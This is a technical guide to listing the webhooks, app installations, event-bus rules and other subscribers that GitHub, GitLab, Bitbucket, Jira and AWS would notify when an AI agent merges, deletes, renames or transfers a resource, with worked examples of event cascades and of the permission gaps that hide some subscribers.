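# Listing Webhook and Event-Notification Subscribers Before an AI Agent Changes a Resource

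## Events, webhooks and where a subscription is recorded

Code hosts, issue trackers, cloud storage services and many other platforms can notify outside systems when something on them changes, and those systems may then act on their own. An AI agent is an AI system that acts on other systems through tools or APIs (interfaces through which programs send each other requests), using credentials someone gave it. When an agent changes a record or file, it may therefore trigger actions in other systems. The agent or its supervisor can often find out beforehand which systems will be notified, because platforms store many of these subscriptions in lists. The lists are in different places, and no single query covers them all.

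Suppose an agent merges a pull request on the code-hosting service GitHub. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a repository, which holds a software project's files and their history. Merging it adds the changes to a branch, often the main version of the code. Shortly afterwards, a message appears in the team's Slack channel, a ticket in the issue tracker Jira changes status, and a server starts deploying the new code to customers. GitHub's *About webhooks* lists all three kinds of effect among the common uses of its notification system.

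The agent learns none of this from the reply to its request. GitHub documents three fields in the reply to a successful merge: the identifier of a commit (a saved change), the value "true" for "merged", and a short success message. According to the documentation, the call triggers notifications, but the reply doesn't include the recipients.

### One webhook from registration to reaction

An event is a platform's record that something happened to a resource. Here the resource is the repository, and the event is GitHub's record of the merge. The chat service, the issue tracker and the deployment server are subscribers, which are systems that receive events about the resource and may act on them. Each subscriber typically has a subscription, a stored setting that specifies which events the platform sends and where. The most common kind is a webhook, which makes the platform send an HTTP request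 (the kind of message a browser sends to a website) to a given address when an event occurs.

Months before the merge, a developer with admin rights registers a webhook for the deployment server through GitHub's website or API. According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for repository webhooks*, the API request contains the server's address, a list of event names, a switch called `active`, and optionally a secret for signing messages. If the developer leaves out the event names, GitHub sends only `push` events. The webhook starts out active if the switch is left out. GitHub stores these settings under an ID number, and an agent can look up that record later.

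The agent's merge can trigger events such as `pull_request`, which GitHub's *Webhook events and payloads* defines as activity on a pull request. GitHub compares the event with the webhook's filter, the condition that decides which events match. For a GitHub webhook, the filter is little more than a list of event names. The registration request has no field for a branch or an author, so a deployment server that needs only merges into the main branch is also notified when someone opens or assigns a pull request. The server's own code has to discard the events it doesn't need, and GitHub's list of webhooks doesn't show that code.

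Jira allows finer filters. A webhook for issue events can carry a query in Jira's search language, such as `project = PRJ AND status = Done`, according to *Webhooks*, the documentation from Jira's maker, Atlassian. An empty query matches every issue in every project, so an agent would be wrong to read a blank filter in a Jira listing as "nothing configured".

If the event matches, GitHub sends the HTTP request. Its headers carry the event's name, the webhook's ID and a unique identifier for the delivery, and its body describes what happened, in which repository and usually by whose action. If the developer set a secret, GitHub adds a signature computed from it, so that the receiver can check where the message came from. (Size can stop a delivery altogether: GitHub does not send a body larger than 25 megabytes.)

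The receiver answers with a status code and begins whatever work its owner programmed. GitHub records the code, the time taken and the receiver's reply, and an agent with the right permission can read this record, but it doesn't cover what the receiver does after replying. Atlassian advises receivers of Jira webhooks to answer quickly and queue the real work for later, so a success code may show only that the message arrived. A deployment triggered by the message may not have started yet and could still fail. A webhook's address may hint at its purpose, but the subscription doesn't describe what the receiver will do.

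### Five places to look

The deployment server's webhook was stored on the repository. A subscription can also be recorded on the container that holds the resource, in an installed app, on an event bus or topic, or only at the receiver. Each place needs its own query, and permission to query one often does not cover another.

An agent identifies itself with a token, a string of characters that it sends with each API request. The token has scopes, which limit the calls the agent can make. GitHub calls these "permissions" on its newer, fine-grained tokens. With a fine-grained token, merging a pull request requires write access to "Contents", and listing the repository's webhooks requires read access to "Webhooks". An agent given only the permissions it needs to merge, as is usually advised, can therefore trigger the webhooks but cannot list them.

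Subscriptions recorded **on the resource** are the easiest to find. On GitHub, `GET /repos/{owner}/{repo}/hooks` lists a repository's webhooks, with each one's address, event names and whether it is active. GitHub returns 30 entries per page by default, so the first page may not be the whole list.

A subscription may be recorded on the container that holds a resource. On GitHub, repositories belong to organizations, which may belong to an enterprise, and a subscription at either level can cover everything below it. GitHub's *Types of webhooks* explains that an organization's webhook can receive events from all the organization's repositories, and that only an organization owner can create or manage one. An administrator with full control over a single repository's settings may therefore lack the rights to inspect the webhooks above it. In Jira, the container is the site. Administrators register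 webhooks for the whole site, and a query at `/rest/webhooks/1.0/webhook` returns them regardless of which project the agent is about to edit.

**Inside an installed app.** An app here is software that an administrator connects to an organization, repository or site and grants certain permissions. Each GitHub App has one webhook, which GitHub creates automatically and which receives no events at first. The app's configuration sets the webhook's events and address, so one configuration can serve many customers, and the app's owner can edit it without changing any customer's repository.

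Jira uses one call, `/rest/api/3/webhook`, to list webhooks that apps register through its REST API, and a different call to list site-wide webhooks. Apps built on Connect, an older Atlassian framework whose support is ending, can also declare webhooks in a descriptor, a file that defines the app. According to Atlassian's documentation, `/rest/api/3/webhook` fetches webhooks registered through the API, so it does not cover those declared in descriptors.

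An app's permissions limit which events it can receive. A GitHub App needs at least read access to "Pull requests" before it can subscribe to `pull_request` events, and a Jira app that registers webhooks through the API must have the scopes for every event in a webhook to receive that webhook. So even if an agent cannot read an installed app's webhook, it can rule out the app for an event if it can see that the app lacks the required permission. Having the permission doesn't show that an app subscribes, since many apps have permissions for events they never subscribe to.

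Some platforms send events to an event bus or topic instead of straight to subscribers, and record subscriptions there. An event bus is a service that receives events from many sources and passes them on according to rules. Each rule selects events that match a pattern and sends them to destinations called targets. *Event bus concepts in Amazon EventBridge* describes a widely used example from Amazon Web Services. Every customer account has a default bus that automatically receives events from Amazon's services. By default, a bus can hold 300 rules with up to five targets each, or 1,500 rule-to-target links in total, and customers can ask for a higher limit.

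To find an event bus's subscribers, an agent has to query the bus for its rules and then each rule for its targets. Permission to change a resource, such as a file in storage, does not by itself include permission to read the bus. Targets can also do more than pass messages along. Amazon Web Services' *Event bus targets in Amazon EventBridge* lists web addresses, programs that run on demand, and a call that terminates virtual servers. Another bus can also be a target, even one in a different account, and the agent's credentials may not let it read that bus's rules.

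A topic is a simpler device, a named channel that sends a copy of each message to everything subscribed to it. An Amazon SNS topic can be a target of a rule, so a rule with one listed target may reach dozens of subscribers. The agent also has to retrieve the topic's list of subscribers.

InfoQ's *AWS Introduces Enhanced Custom Event Buses for EventBridge* (2026) reports that Amazon has added a type of event bus that an organization can share across accounts. On this bus, a target belongs to a "subscriber" instead of a rule, and each subscriber has exactly one target. Amazon now labels the older custom type "Classic". A script that lists rules and their targets works for classic buses but needs another query to cover the new ones.

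**Only at the receiver.** A system can also learn of a change by polling, which means repeatedly asking the platform whether anything has changed. Polling needs no subscription, so the platform has none to list. GitHub recommends webhooks for watching many resources but suggests plain API calls for occasional needs or a small set of resources, so polling is not unusual. A deployment server that checks the main branch every five minutes will still deploy the agent's merge, only a little later than one with a webhook. The polling schedule is in the server's own configuration, so finding it means looking there or asking whoever runs the server.

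Shared business applications are also divided into tenants. A tenant is one customer's separately administered area, like an account in a cloud. Atlassian, for instance, limits a Connect app to 100 API-registered webhooks per tenant. A query made with one tenant's credentials covers that tenant's records. If a subscriber copies the data into a second tenant, any subscriptions there are separate and have their own permissions.

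### Setting subscribers off, and cutting them off

A change can trigger a subscriber unintentionally, as when a merge starts an unwanted deployment. It can also cut a subscriber off, so that a system somebody relies on stops receiving events or can no longer find the resource. This second harm is easier to overlook because often the only sign is a gap in something like the nightly backup or the compliance log from that day on.

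When an agent deletes a Jira issue, subscribers to deletion events receive a notice and may act on it, and the issue produces no further updates for anyone. An ordinary edit can also stop a subscriber from receiving updates. If a webhook's filter selects issues in project PRJ, and an agent moves an issue from PRJ to another project, later updates to that issue no longer match the filter. The webhook would still appear as active in a list.

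Renaming a GitHub repository is mostly safe, with some exceptions. GitHub's *Renaming a repository* states that web links and Git operations that use the old name are redirected to the new one, but project website addresses are not. GitHub also doesn't redirect calls to an action (a reusable automation step) hosted in the renamed repository, so every workflow that uses the action fails with the error "repository not found". Those workflows may belong to other teams, and they aren't on the subscriber list because they depend on the repository's name without subscribing to anything. Finding them requires searching for references to the name.

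When a repository is transferred to a new owner, the effect on each subscriber depends on where its subscription is recorded. Webhooks stored on the repository remain associated with it, according to GitHub's *Transferring a repository*. An organization's webhooks cover the repositories it owns, so the old organization's webhooks should stop receiving the repository's events, and the new organization's may start. An agent planning a transfer therefore has to check both organizations. Installed apps can also lose access. *Transferring a GitHub repo to a new organization*, a thread on the support forum of the hosting company Render, advises giving Render's GitHub app access to the destination organization. Render cannot deploy the customer's application until the owner has finished both the transfer and that configuration.

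### The task in four steps

Before a change, the agent or its supervisor has four things to do, and the order matters.

1. Derive the events. "Merge this pull request" is an instruction, while subscriptions refer to event names such as `pull_request` and `push`. Without the names there is nothing to compare the filters with. For a rename or transfer, this step also includes working out which links and permissions the change will break.
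2. List the subscriptions in each place that could hold one, and keep those whose filters match. In the merge example that means the repository, its organization and enterprise, the installed apps, and any bus or topic to which these forward events.
3. Judge how complete the list is. An empty result from the repository's webhook call supports the claim that the repository has no webhooks of its own. It says nothing about an organization's webhook or a server that polls. The agent should note which places it searched, which ones its token could not open, and which ones have no list.
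4. Decide whether to go ahead, change the plan, or first ask someone who knows the missing part. A known deployment server may be the whole point of the merge, and an unknown address may be a reason to wait. How much an incomplete list matters depends on what the change could set off or cut off, and on whether anyone could undo it.

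## Working out which events a change will send

GitHub, Atlassian and many other platforms publish an event catalogue, a reference page with an entry for each event the platform can send. An agent can use it to find the names of the events a planned API call would trigger. This takes some work because the catalogues are organized by event, not by the call that causes it.

An agent can learn from GitHub's catalogue when an event occurs and who can receive it. For example, the `delete` event occurs when someone deletes a branch or tag, but not when someone deletes more than three tags at once. Repository webhooks, organization webhooks and GitHub Apps can receive it, but enterprise webhooks cannot. A GitHub App needs read access to "Contents" to subscribe. Many other entries list actions, which are subtypes such as `opened` or `closed`, but a webhook cannot subscribe to a single action.

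One call can change several objects, so a workable method is to list every object the call will change, including those the platform changes as a consequence, and then look up the events for each.

### Merging a pull request and deleting its branch

Suppose an agent merges a pull request from the branch `fix-login` into `main`, the repository's default branch. The description contains the word "Fixes" before the numbers of two issues, one of them in another repository. A colleague has a second pull request open to merge into `fix-login`. The repository is set to have GitHub delete branches after merging.

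Merging a pull request closes it, as GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows* explains, so subscribers receive a `pull_request` event with the action `closed`. The `merged` field is true if the pull request was merged and false if somebody closed it without merging. The catalogue has no event or action called "merged", so an agent that searches the event names for "merge" will instead find `merge_group`, which concerns a queue where pull requests wait for checks before merging. Only GitHub Apps can receive that event.

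The new commits on `main` produce a `push` event. GitHub then closes each linked issue, which produces an `issues` event with the action `closed`. According to GitHub's *Linking a pull request to an issue*, people can create these links by hand or with forms of "close", "fix" and "resolve" in the pull request's description or a commit message. A keyword in a commit message closes the issue without making the pull request appear as linked, so the agent has to read the commit messages too. GitHub sends the event for the issue in the other repository to that repository's webhooks, so the agent has to search that repository as well. If the pull request targeted a non-default branch, GitHub would ignore the keywords in its description.

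The merge call will also delete `fix-login`, though the agent didn't request it, because this repository is set to delete head branches after a merge. GitHub's *Automatically delete head branches of pull requests* (2019) introduced the setting, and GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull requests* shows it in the pull request data as `delete_branch_on_merge`, so the agent can check it beforehand. The deletion produces a `delete` event and a second `push` event, because GitHub counts removing a branch as a push. A deployment server subscribed to `push` therefore gets two requests from one merge. If its code checks neither the branch name nor the `deleted` field, it may deploy twice.

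The colleague's pull request loses the branch it was meant to merge into. GitHub used to close such pull requests, but since its *Pull Request Retargeting* (2020) it changes their target branch to the merged pull request's target, which is `main` here. Subscribers probably receive a `pull_request` event with the action `edited`.

Deleting `fix-login` before the merge would have a different result. GitHub's *Delete a branch with an open pull request* (2022) warns that deleting a branch on the website, which asks for confirmation first, closes every open pull request associated with it. An agent using the API gets no such prompt, so it should check for open pull requests itself.

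| Event | Cause in the example | Webhooks that can receive it |
|---|---|---|
| `pull_request` (`closed`, `merged` true) | The merge closes the pull request | Repository, organization, GitHub App |
| `push` | `main` gains the new commits | Repository, organization, GitHub App |
| `issues` (`closed`), twice | GitHub closes the two linked issues | Repository, organization, GitHub App, for each issue's own repository |
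| `delete` | GitHub deletes `fix-login` | Repository, organization, GitHub App |
| `push` (`deleted` true) | The same deletion | Repository, organization, GitHub App |
| `pull_request` (probably `edited`) | The colleague's pull request gets a new target | Repository, organization, GitHub App |
| `workflow_run`, `workflow_job` | Only if the merge starts an automated workflow | Repository, organization, GitHub App, enterprise |
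| `page_build` | Only if `main` is the source of a GitHub Pages website | Repository, organization, GitHub App |

One call sends seven events, not counting the two conditional rows. Enterprise webhooks can receive none of these seven. They matter only if the merge starts a workflow in GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, which also receives pushes. If no workflow will run in the repository, an agent can rule out enterprise webhooks even if it cannot read the enterprise's settings. If the agent itself runs inside a workflow and merges with the token GitHub supplies there (`GITHUB_TOKEN`), the merge starts no further workflows.

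For most events, an app's permission shows only that it could subscribe. The exception is checks, the test results that apps attach to commits. GitHub automatically subscribes every app with write access to "Checks" to the `check_run` and `check_suite` events. It normally opens a check suite when someone pushes code, so the agent should expect a merge to notify every installed app with this permission, unless the app's owner has switched off its webhook.

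### Cascades in Jira

In Jira, deleting an issue also deletes its comments, attachments and links to other issues. A subscriber to all deletion events receives `jira:issue_deleted`, followed by a `comment_deleted`, `attachment_deleted` or `issuelink_deleted` event for each comment, attachment or link. A single call can therefore trigger events for comments the agent never looked at.

Atlassian sends these events in two flows and marks each request with a header that identifies its flow. The event for the issue itself goes in the Primary flow and should arrive within 30 seconds. The dependent events go in the Secondary flow, which Atlassian also uses for bulk updates, and may take up to 15 minutes. Jira limits the number of requests open at once for each pair of tenant and host (the server named in the webhook's address). The default limits are 20 for Primary and 10 for Secondary, and Atlassian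 may change them without notice.

These figures can be used to make a rough forecast. Suppose an agent deletes 200 issues one by one, each with 6 comments and 2 attachments. Each deletion produces 1 + 6 + 2 = 9 events, for a total of 1,800 (200 Primary and 1,600 Secondary). If three unfiltered webhooks subscribe to all these events, Jira sends 5,400 requests.

If a receiver takes 0.5 seconds to answer and Jira keeps ten Secondary requests open, the receiver handles 10 / 0.5 = 20 requests per second, so the 1,600 dependent events take 1,600 / 20 = 80 seconds. The 200 Primary events, at 40 per second, take 5 seconds.

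The 80 seconds apply to each host and rest on several assumptions:

- The three webhooks point to three different hosts. If they share one, it has to take 4,800 Secondary requests under the same limit, which needs 240 seconds.
- The issues have no links, logged work or subtasks, each of which could add events.
- Every request succeeds the first time, and Jira always has ten waiting to go. An agent that deletes fewer than 2.5 issues per second builds up no queue, since the eight dependent events of one issue take 0.4 seconds.
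- The default limits apply.

The receiver's speed matters most. At about 5.6 seconds per answer, the 1,600 requests would take the full 15 minutes that Atlassian allows for the Secondary flow. On a shared host, they would take that long at just under 1.9 seconds per answer. In either case, requests can still be arriving after the agent's last call has returned, so an agent that checks for side effects immediately may miss some. It could instead delete one issue, wait, and check for side effects before deleting the other 199.

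### Missing events and repeated deliveries

An agent that relies on the catalogue may also expect requests that never arrive. If the agent deletes the same project as a whole, Jira sends no `issue_deleted` webhooks for the issues inside it, which Atlassian lists as a known issue. A subscriber that copies Jira issues into a reporting database and listens only for issue deletions would keep all 200 issues in that database. For the project itself, Jira has a `project_deleted` event for a deletion and a `project_soft_deleted` event for a move to the trash.

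GitHub also skips events for some bulk operations. It creates no `push` events when someone pushes more than 5,000 branches at once, and none for tags when someone pushes more than three tags at once. The three-tag limit applies to `create` and `delete` events too. An agent that deletes four old release tags in one operation therefore triggers no `delete` events, while deleting them one at a time triggers four. Deleting tags in bulk isn't a safe way to avoid side effects, because a subscriber that keeps its own list of releases would keep offering versions that no longer exist.

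GitHub's 25-megabyte cap on requests can have the same result for a single large event, and Atlassian has the same cap. GitHub gives the example of a `create` event after someone pushes many branches or tags at once. An agent can't easily calculate a request's size in advance, but it can split a very large change into smaller ones if a subscriber depends on the notification.

Some subscribers get the same event more than once. When a Jira delivery fails, Jira retries it up to five times, waiting 5 to 15 minutes before each attempt. A failure is a timeout, a broken connection or one of several status codes, including every 5xx server error. If the receiver processed the first request but failed to confirm it, the retry is a duplicate. Each request carries an identifier that stays the same across retries, so the receiver can recognize and discard duplicates. A receiver that doesn't check the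 identifier might send a customer the same cancellation notice twice.

Overload makes both problems more likely. If a receiver has not answered successfully for 30 minutes, Jira makes only one attempt per webhook until a delivery succeeds. A large deletion could therefore overwhelm a slow receiver and make it miss unrelated events from other people's work. Jira records the webhooks that used up their retries, and the receiver's owner can fetch this record through the API if they know to check it.

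### Matching events to subscriptions

With a list of events, the agent can test any subscription it finds. An event reaches a subscriber if the subscription covers the changed resource and includes the event's type, and the event passes the subscription's filter. If any condition fails, the agent can rule out that subscription for that event, though the subscriber may have another subscription elsewhere.

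An organization webhook on GitHub covers all of the organization's repositories. If it subscribes to `issues`, the merge in the earlier example triggers it when GitHub closes the linked issues, even though it does not subscribe to pull request events. An agent that tested only for `pull_request` and `push` would have missed it. A GitHub App's webhook covers only the repositories and organizations the app has been given access to. GitHub notes that an app installed on an enterprise gets no webhooks unless it is also installed on the organizations inside it.

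The same test works on other platforms, but an agent has to read the filters more closely. Microsoft's *Understand event filtering for Event Grid subscriptions* describes the options on Event Grid, the event service in Microsoft's Azure cloud. A subscription can select events by type, by the beginning or end of the event's subject (text that identifies the resource, such as a file's path), and by comparing other fields with set values. Storage services such as Amazon S3 have their own event types, which an agent can test in the same way.

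A Jira webhook may receive more or fewer events than its search query and event types suggest. Webhooks that apps register through the REST API must include a search query even for events about sprints (a team's fixed work periods) and versions, but Atlassian ignores the query for those events. A webhook registered for them with the query `project = PRJ` therefore also receives sprint and version events from elsewhere on the site. For issue updates, an app can also limit its webhook to changes in particular fields. If an agent only corrects an issue's title, the change may not reach a subscriber that watches the status field, even though the project and event type match.

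A change can also alter the field that a filter tests. If the filter is `status = Done` and the agent reopens a finished issue, the old value passes and the new one fails. The cautious approach is to count the subscriber as reached if either value passes. If the agent cannot read or evaluate a filter, it should also count that subscriber as reached.

The test misses one kind of Jira webhook. Jira administrators can attach a webhook to a transition, a step that moves an issue from one status to another, and Jira calls it whenever an issue takes that step. Atlassian recommends deselecting all events on such a webhook, because otherwise Jira sends two requests, one for the event and one for the transition. A webhook with an empty event list may therefore look inactive but still fire when the agent marks an issue as resolved. The agent or its supervisor has to read the transition's settings to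 find out whether it will.

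## Listing subscribers of a GitHub, GitLab or Bitbucket repository

An agent can only test the subscriptions it has found. GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket each record subscriptions at several levels, and the calls and permissions needed to list them differ by level.

### The repository's own webhooks

GitHub's `GET /repos/{owner}/{repo}/hooks` returns one entry per webhook. Each entry includes the address, the event names, the `active` switch, the dates when the webhook was created and last updated, and a `last_response` field with the status of the latest delivery. A success code in that field suggests that a server is still answering at that address.

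An agent can rule out a webhook if `active` is false, but not because `last_response` is empty. GitHub warns that `last_response` may be null if there were no deliveries within the last 30 days. A webhook that only listens for `release` events can go months without a delivery and then react to the release the agent is about to publish.

Two entries can belong to the same subscriber. GitHub lets several webhooks share one configuration as long as their events don't overlap, so a server may appear once with `push` and again with `issues`. To count subscribers, an agent should group the entries by address and combine their event lists.

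A fine-grained token needs read access to the repository's "Webhooks". With GitHub's older "classic" tokens, reading a single webhook's configuration requires the `read:repo_hook` scope or the much broader `repo` scope. Repository admins can find the same webhooks in the repository's settings.

GitHub allows at most 20 webhooks per event type on each repository, organization, or enterprise. A repository's full list can be longer than 20, because a webhook for `push` and one for `issues` count toward different limits. An agent can request up to 100 entries per page, but the response doesn't include a total count.

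Because of the limit, an agent whose token can list the repository's webhooks but not the organization's can miss at most 20 webhooks that receive the `push` event from a merge, plus one for each installed app.

### The organization's webhooks

`GET /orgs/{org}/hooks` lists an organization's webhooks. According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for organization webhooks*, the caller must be an organization owner or have the "Manage organization webhooks" permission. GitHub's overview of webhook types mentions only owners, so a supervisor may not realize that an owner can delegate this task.

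To list an organization's webhooks, a fine-grained token needs read access to the organization permission "Webhooks". The repository permission of the same name isn't enough. A classic token needs the `admin:org_hook` scope, which also lets it create and delete the organization's webhooks, so a fine-grained token with read access is safer for an agent that only needs to list them.

Each entry contains the webhook's address, event names and `active` switch. GitHub's sample reply has no `last_response` field but links to each webhook's deliveries, so checking whether a server has been answering takes another request.

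An agent should also look for an asterisk in the list of events, because setting the events to `["*"]` subscribes an organization webhook to every possible event. A script that searches the list only for `push` would miss that webhook, which probably receives more of the agent's changes than any other.

GitHub's settings for an organization webhook have no field for selecting repositories, but the receiver can filter events by repository. For example, customers who connect AWS's build service to a whole GitHub organization or enterprise can add a filter on the repository's name. That filter is stored in the build project's configuration, so a build server that appears in GitHub's list to react to every repository may react to only one.

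### Webhooks that even an owner cannot list

An OAuth app is outside software that a person authorizes to act for them on GitHub. Unlike a GitHub App, it has no automatic webhook. But if an organization owner authorizes it with the `admin:org_hook` scope, it can register ordinary webhooks on the organization. A time-tracking service might register one when an owner clicks a "Connect to GitHub" button in the service's settings.

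GitHub restricts who can see these webhooks:

- An OAuth app cannot list, view or edit webhooks that it did not create.
- A user cannot list, view or edit webhooks that an OAuth app created.

The documentation makes no exception for owners, so an owner who calls the API with a personal token may get an incomplete list. No field in the documented reply would reveal the gap. According to an unofficial copy of GitHub's older API documentation, the rule exists to protect sensitive data that a webhook's configuration may contain. For example, an address can include a secret key.

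Which webhooks an agent can list depends on how it connects. An agent built as an OAuth app can list only the webhooks it created, which is usually none. It could get an empty list from an organization that has dozens of webhooks, even if it acts for an owner and has the right scope. An agent with the owner's personal token would get the webhooks that people registered by hand, but not those that OAuth apps registered. Only the app that created each of those can list it, so no single credential is sure to return the full list.

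GitHub's reference for repository webhooks doesn't contain this rule, so the gap seems to be specific to organizations. The rule appears next to the scopes for classic and OAuth tokens, and GitHub doesn't say whether it also applies to fine-grained tokens. Since a fine-grained token also acts for a user, an owner should assume the rule applies.

The owner can find some of the hidden webhooks by asking which outside services people have connected to the organization and checking the GitHub settings in each one. The limit of 20 webhooks per event also helps a little. If the owner's list shows three webhooks for `push`, at most 17 more are hidden, assuming GitHub counts hidden webhooks toward the limit.

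### Enterprise-wide webhooks

Enterprise owners manage GitHub's enterprise-level webhooks, which GitHub calls global webhooks (*Managing global webhooks*). GitHub mentions both the web interface and the REST API for repository and organization webhooks, but only the web interface for global webhooks. An agent that works through the API will usually have to ask an enterprise owner for a list of global webhooks.

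GitHub's *REST API endpoints for global webhooks* documents `GET /admin/hooks`, which lists the global webhooks on Enterprise Server, the edition of GitHub that customers run on their own machines. The response includes each webhook's address, events and `active` switch, but the sample has no `last_response`. Only site administrators can use the call, and only with a classic token. Anyone else gets a 404 error. A site administrator's token would give an agent far more access than it needs to read this list, so it makes more sense for the administrator to run the call and pass on the result.

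On GitHub Enterprise Server, global webhooks can subscribe to eight event types: `organization`, `user`, `repository`, `team`, `member`, `membership`, `fork` and `ping`. A merge triggers none of these, but GitHub gives deleting a repository as an example of an event they can report.

For a GitHub repository owned by a person rather than an organization, the agent needs only the repository's own webhook list and the apps installed on the owner's account, because GitHub doesn't offer webhooks for individual user accounts.

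### GitHub Apps

A GitHub App's webhook is part of the app's own configuration, so installing the app on a repository doesn't add an entry to the repository's list of webhooks. Several apps can therefore receive an event for every push to a repository whose webhook list is empty.

The app's webhook configuration also includes the address, which `GET /app/hook/config` returns. GitHub accepts this call only with a JSON Web Token, a credential signed with the app's private key. User access tokens, installation tokens and fine-grained personal tokens don't work, so in practice only whoever runs the app can look up the address.

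An organization owner can still learn a good deal from `GET /orgs/{org}/installations`, which lists the GitHub Apps installed in the organization. GitHub requires an owner for this call, with the `admin:read` scope on a classic token or read access to the organization's "Administration" on a fine-grained one. The reply starts with a total count, so the agent can tell whether it has retrieved every page. Each entry includes:

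- `app_slug`, a short form of the app's name
- `permissions`, what the organization has allowed the app to do
- `events`, the events the installation receives
- `repository_selection`, either `all` or `selected`
- `suspended_at`, the time of a suspension, or null

The entry doesn't include the URL that receives the events. It contains several URLs, but they all lead to GitHub's own pages and API.

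The `events` field lists which of the events allowed by its permissions an app has subscribed to. In GitHub's sample entry, the app has read access to pull requests, so it could subscribe to `pull_request` events. Its `events` field contains only `deployment` and `deployment_status`, so a merge alone would not notify it. But the field may leave out automatic subscriptions to check events. One of GitHub's sample installations has write access to "Checks", yet its `events` field contains only `push` and `pull_request`. This is weak evidence because it is sample data, but an agent should still assume that a push notifies any app with write access to "Checks", whatever the field contains.

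If `suspended_at` has a date, the agent can rule the app out for now, since GitHub blocks webhook events to suspended apps. An app without a date may still receive nothing, because its owner can switch off its webhook and the installation entry has no field that shows this.

If an app has access to selected repositories, the organization's list doesn't name them. The app's entry links to a call that lists them, but only the app itself can make that call. `GET /repos/{owner}/{repo}/installation` is also for the app itself, and it returns only the calling app's own installation, not every app on the repository.

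The simplest place to look is the repository's settings, where GitHub lists the apps that have access to that repository under "Integrations" and then "GitHub Apps". An agent working through a browser should read this page and go no further, because the "Configure" button next to each app opens the settings of the whole organization or personal account, where a change affects every repository the app can use.

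A GitHub App installed on an enterprise can also use the API to list all the apps installed on one of the enterprise's organizations, and then the names of the repositories each app can access. The enterprise app needs read access for the "Enterprise organization installations" permission. GitHub documents these calls for its hosted enterprise product and for the upcoming version 3.22 of Enterprise Server. A company with many agents could set up one read-only app for these lookups instead of giving each agent an owner's token.

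An agent that knows an app's short name can look up who runs it by calling `GET /apps/{app_slug}`, which requires no permissions. GitHub returns the app's owner, website, description, and requested permissions and events, but not the address that receives the events. This is often enough to find out which company to ask. An agent that can't read the installation list can often find app names on the comments and test results that apps post on pull requests, but it will miss apps that only receive events.

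### One repository, two credentials

Suppose the repository `shop` belongs to the organization `acme`. The repository has two webhooks, the organization has three, and four installed apps have access to the repository. An agent is about to make the merge described earlier, which will close a pull request and two issues, update `main` and delete a branch.

The agent first searches for subscribers with a fine-grained token that can read the repository's "Webhooks". An organization owner then repeats the search with a token that can also read the organization's "Webhooks" and "Administration".

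| Subscription | Events | Repository token | Organization owner | Does the merge notify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository webhook: deployment server | `push` | Address and events | Address and events | Yes |
| Repository webhook: team chat | `pull_request` | Address and events | Address and events | Yes |
| Organization webhook: compliance log | `*` | Nothing | Address and events | Yes |
| Organization webhook: staff directory | `member` | Nothing | Address and events | No |
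| Organization webhook: time tracker, created by an OAuth app | `issues` | Nothing | Nothing | Yes |
| App: automated tests (all repositories) | `pull_request` | Nothing | Name and events, no address | Yes |
| App: release dashboard (selected repositories) | `deployment` | Nothing | Name and events, no address | Not directly |
| App: project planner (selected repositories) | `issues`, `push` | Nothing | Name and events, no address | Yes |
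| App: old code scanner, suspended (all repositories) | `push` | Nothing | Name, events and suspension, no address | No |

Listing with the repository token shows two of the nine subscriptions, while the owner can see eight. The merge notifies six subscribers, of which the token's list includes two and the owner's five. The agent's first list is easy to mistake for a complete one because both of its entries are real subscribers with working addresses.

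The owner sees four receiving addresses. For the apps, the owner knows the names and events but not where GitHub sends the data. The installation list also doesn't show whether `shop` is among the repositories selected for the dashboard and the planner. Until the owner has checked the repository's settings page, they should assume the planner is notified.

The time tracker is the only subscriber that both searches miss. If it stops timing a task and bills the client when an issue closes, the merge will trigger both actions. The owner would have to remember that somebody connected the service or ask around to find it.

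The release dashboard doesn't subscribe to any event the merge triggers directly. But the deployment server reacts to the push, and if it records its new deployment on GitHub, GitHub sends the dashboard a `deployment` event. To predict this, an agent has to work out what each subscriber will do on GitHub in response, then repeat the matching test for the events those actions trigger.

A person with admin rights on `shop` who isn't an organization owner can read the repository's webhooks and find the names of all four apps on its settings page, but can't open the organization's list. If an agent with a narrow token asked this person to check the settings page, it would learn of six subscriptions instead of two.

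### GitLab

GitLab stores each repository inside a project. Projects belong to groups, which can contain other groups. GitLab supports webhooks on a project, a group, or a whole installation, where they are called system hooks.

| Level | Call | Role needed |
|---|---|---|
| Project webhooks | `GET /projects/:id/hooks` | Maintainer or Owner of the project |
| Group webhooks | `GET /groups/:id/hooks` | Owner of the group |
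| System hooks | `GET /hooks` | Administrator of the installation |
| Built-in integrations | `GET /projects/:id/integrations` | Maintainer or Owner of the project |

A token with the `read_api` scope can read a GitLab project's webhooks if its user has the right role. GitLab normally lets only Maintainers and Owners merge into the default branch, so an agent that can merge there often has the role it needs to list webhooks. An agent with the lower Developer role may be able to merge into other branches without being able to see any webhooks. On GitHub, the permissions to merge and to list webhooks are separate.

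GitLab's entries have a true-or-false field for each event type, such as `push_events` or `merge_requests_events` ("merge request" is GitLab's term for a pull request), instead of a list of event names. A project webhook can also have a branch filter for pushes. If the filter on a deployment server's webhook is `production`, an agent that pushes to `main` can rule the webhook out, which it couldn't do from GitHub's list. The `alert_status` field shows whether GitLab has disabled a webhook after repeated failures. Addresses may be partly masked, because GitLab lets people hide the sensitive parts.

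Group webhooks are available only on GitLab's paid tiers. They cover every project in the group and its subgroups, so for a project at `acme/web/shop` the agent has to query both `acme/web` and `acme`. Someone who owns `acme/web` but not `acme` sees only part of the list.

GitLab system hooks can report pushes and merge requests from every project on an installation. A company that runs its own GitLab can ask its administrator for a list of them. GitLab.com customers share an installation that GitLab runs and have no access to its system hooks.

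The subscribers most likely to be overlooked are GitLab's built-in integrations with services such as Slack and Jira, which people switch on in a project's settings. They react to many of the same events as webhooks but don't appear in the webhook list. The integrations call returns the active ones, with their names and event fields. A project with an empty webhook list may still post every merge to a chat channel, so the agent needs to make both calls. Companies often run older versions of GitLab, where the roles, tiers and field names can differ from those given here.

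### Bitbucket

Bitbucket Cloud, Atlassian's code host, groups repositories into workspaces. It has two webhook lists:

- `GET /2.0/repositories/{workspace}/{repo_slug}/hooks` for a repository, which needs a repository administrator
- `GET /2.0/workspaces/{workspace}/hooks` for a workspace, which needs a workspace administrator

A Bitbucket workspace webhook receives events from every repository in the workspace, like an organization webhook on GitHub. The repository and workspace lists both include each webhook's address, description, event names and whether it is active. A carefully written description can help the agent identify the server's purpose.

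Bitbucket has a separate OAuth scope, `webhook`, that allows reading existing webhooks without access to the repository's code. A supervisor can use it to have one agent list subscribers and leave the merging to another.

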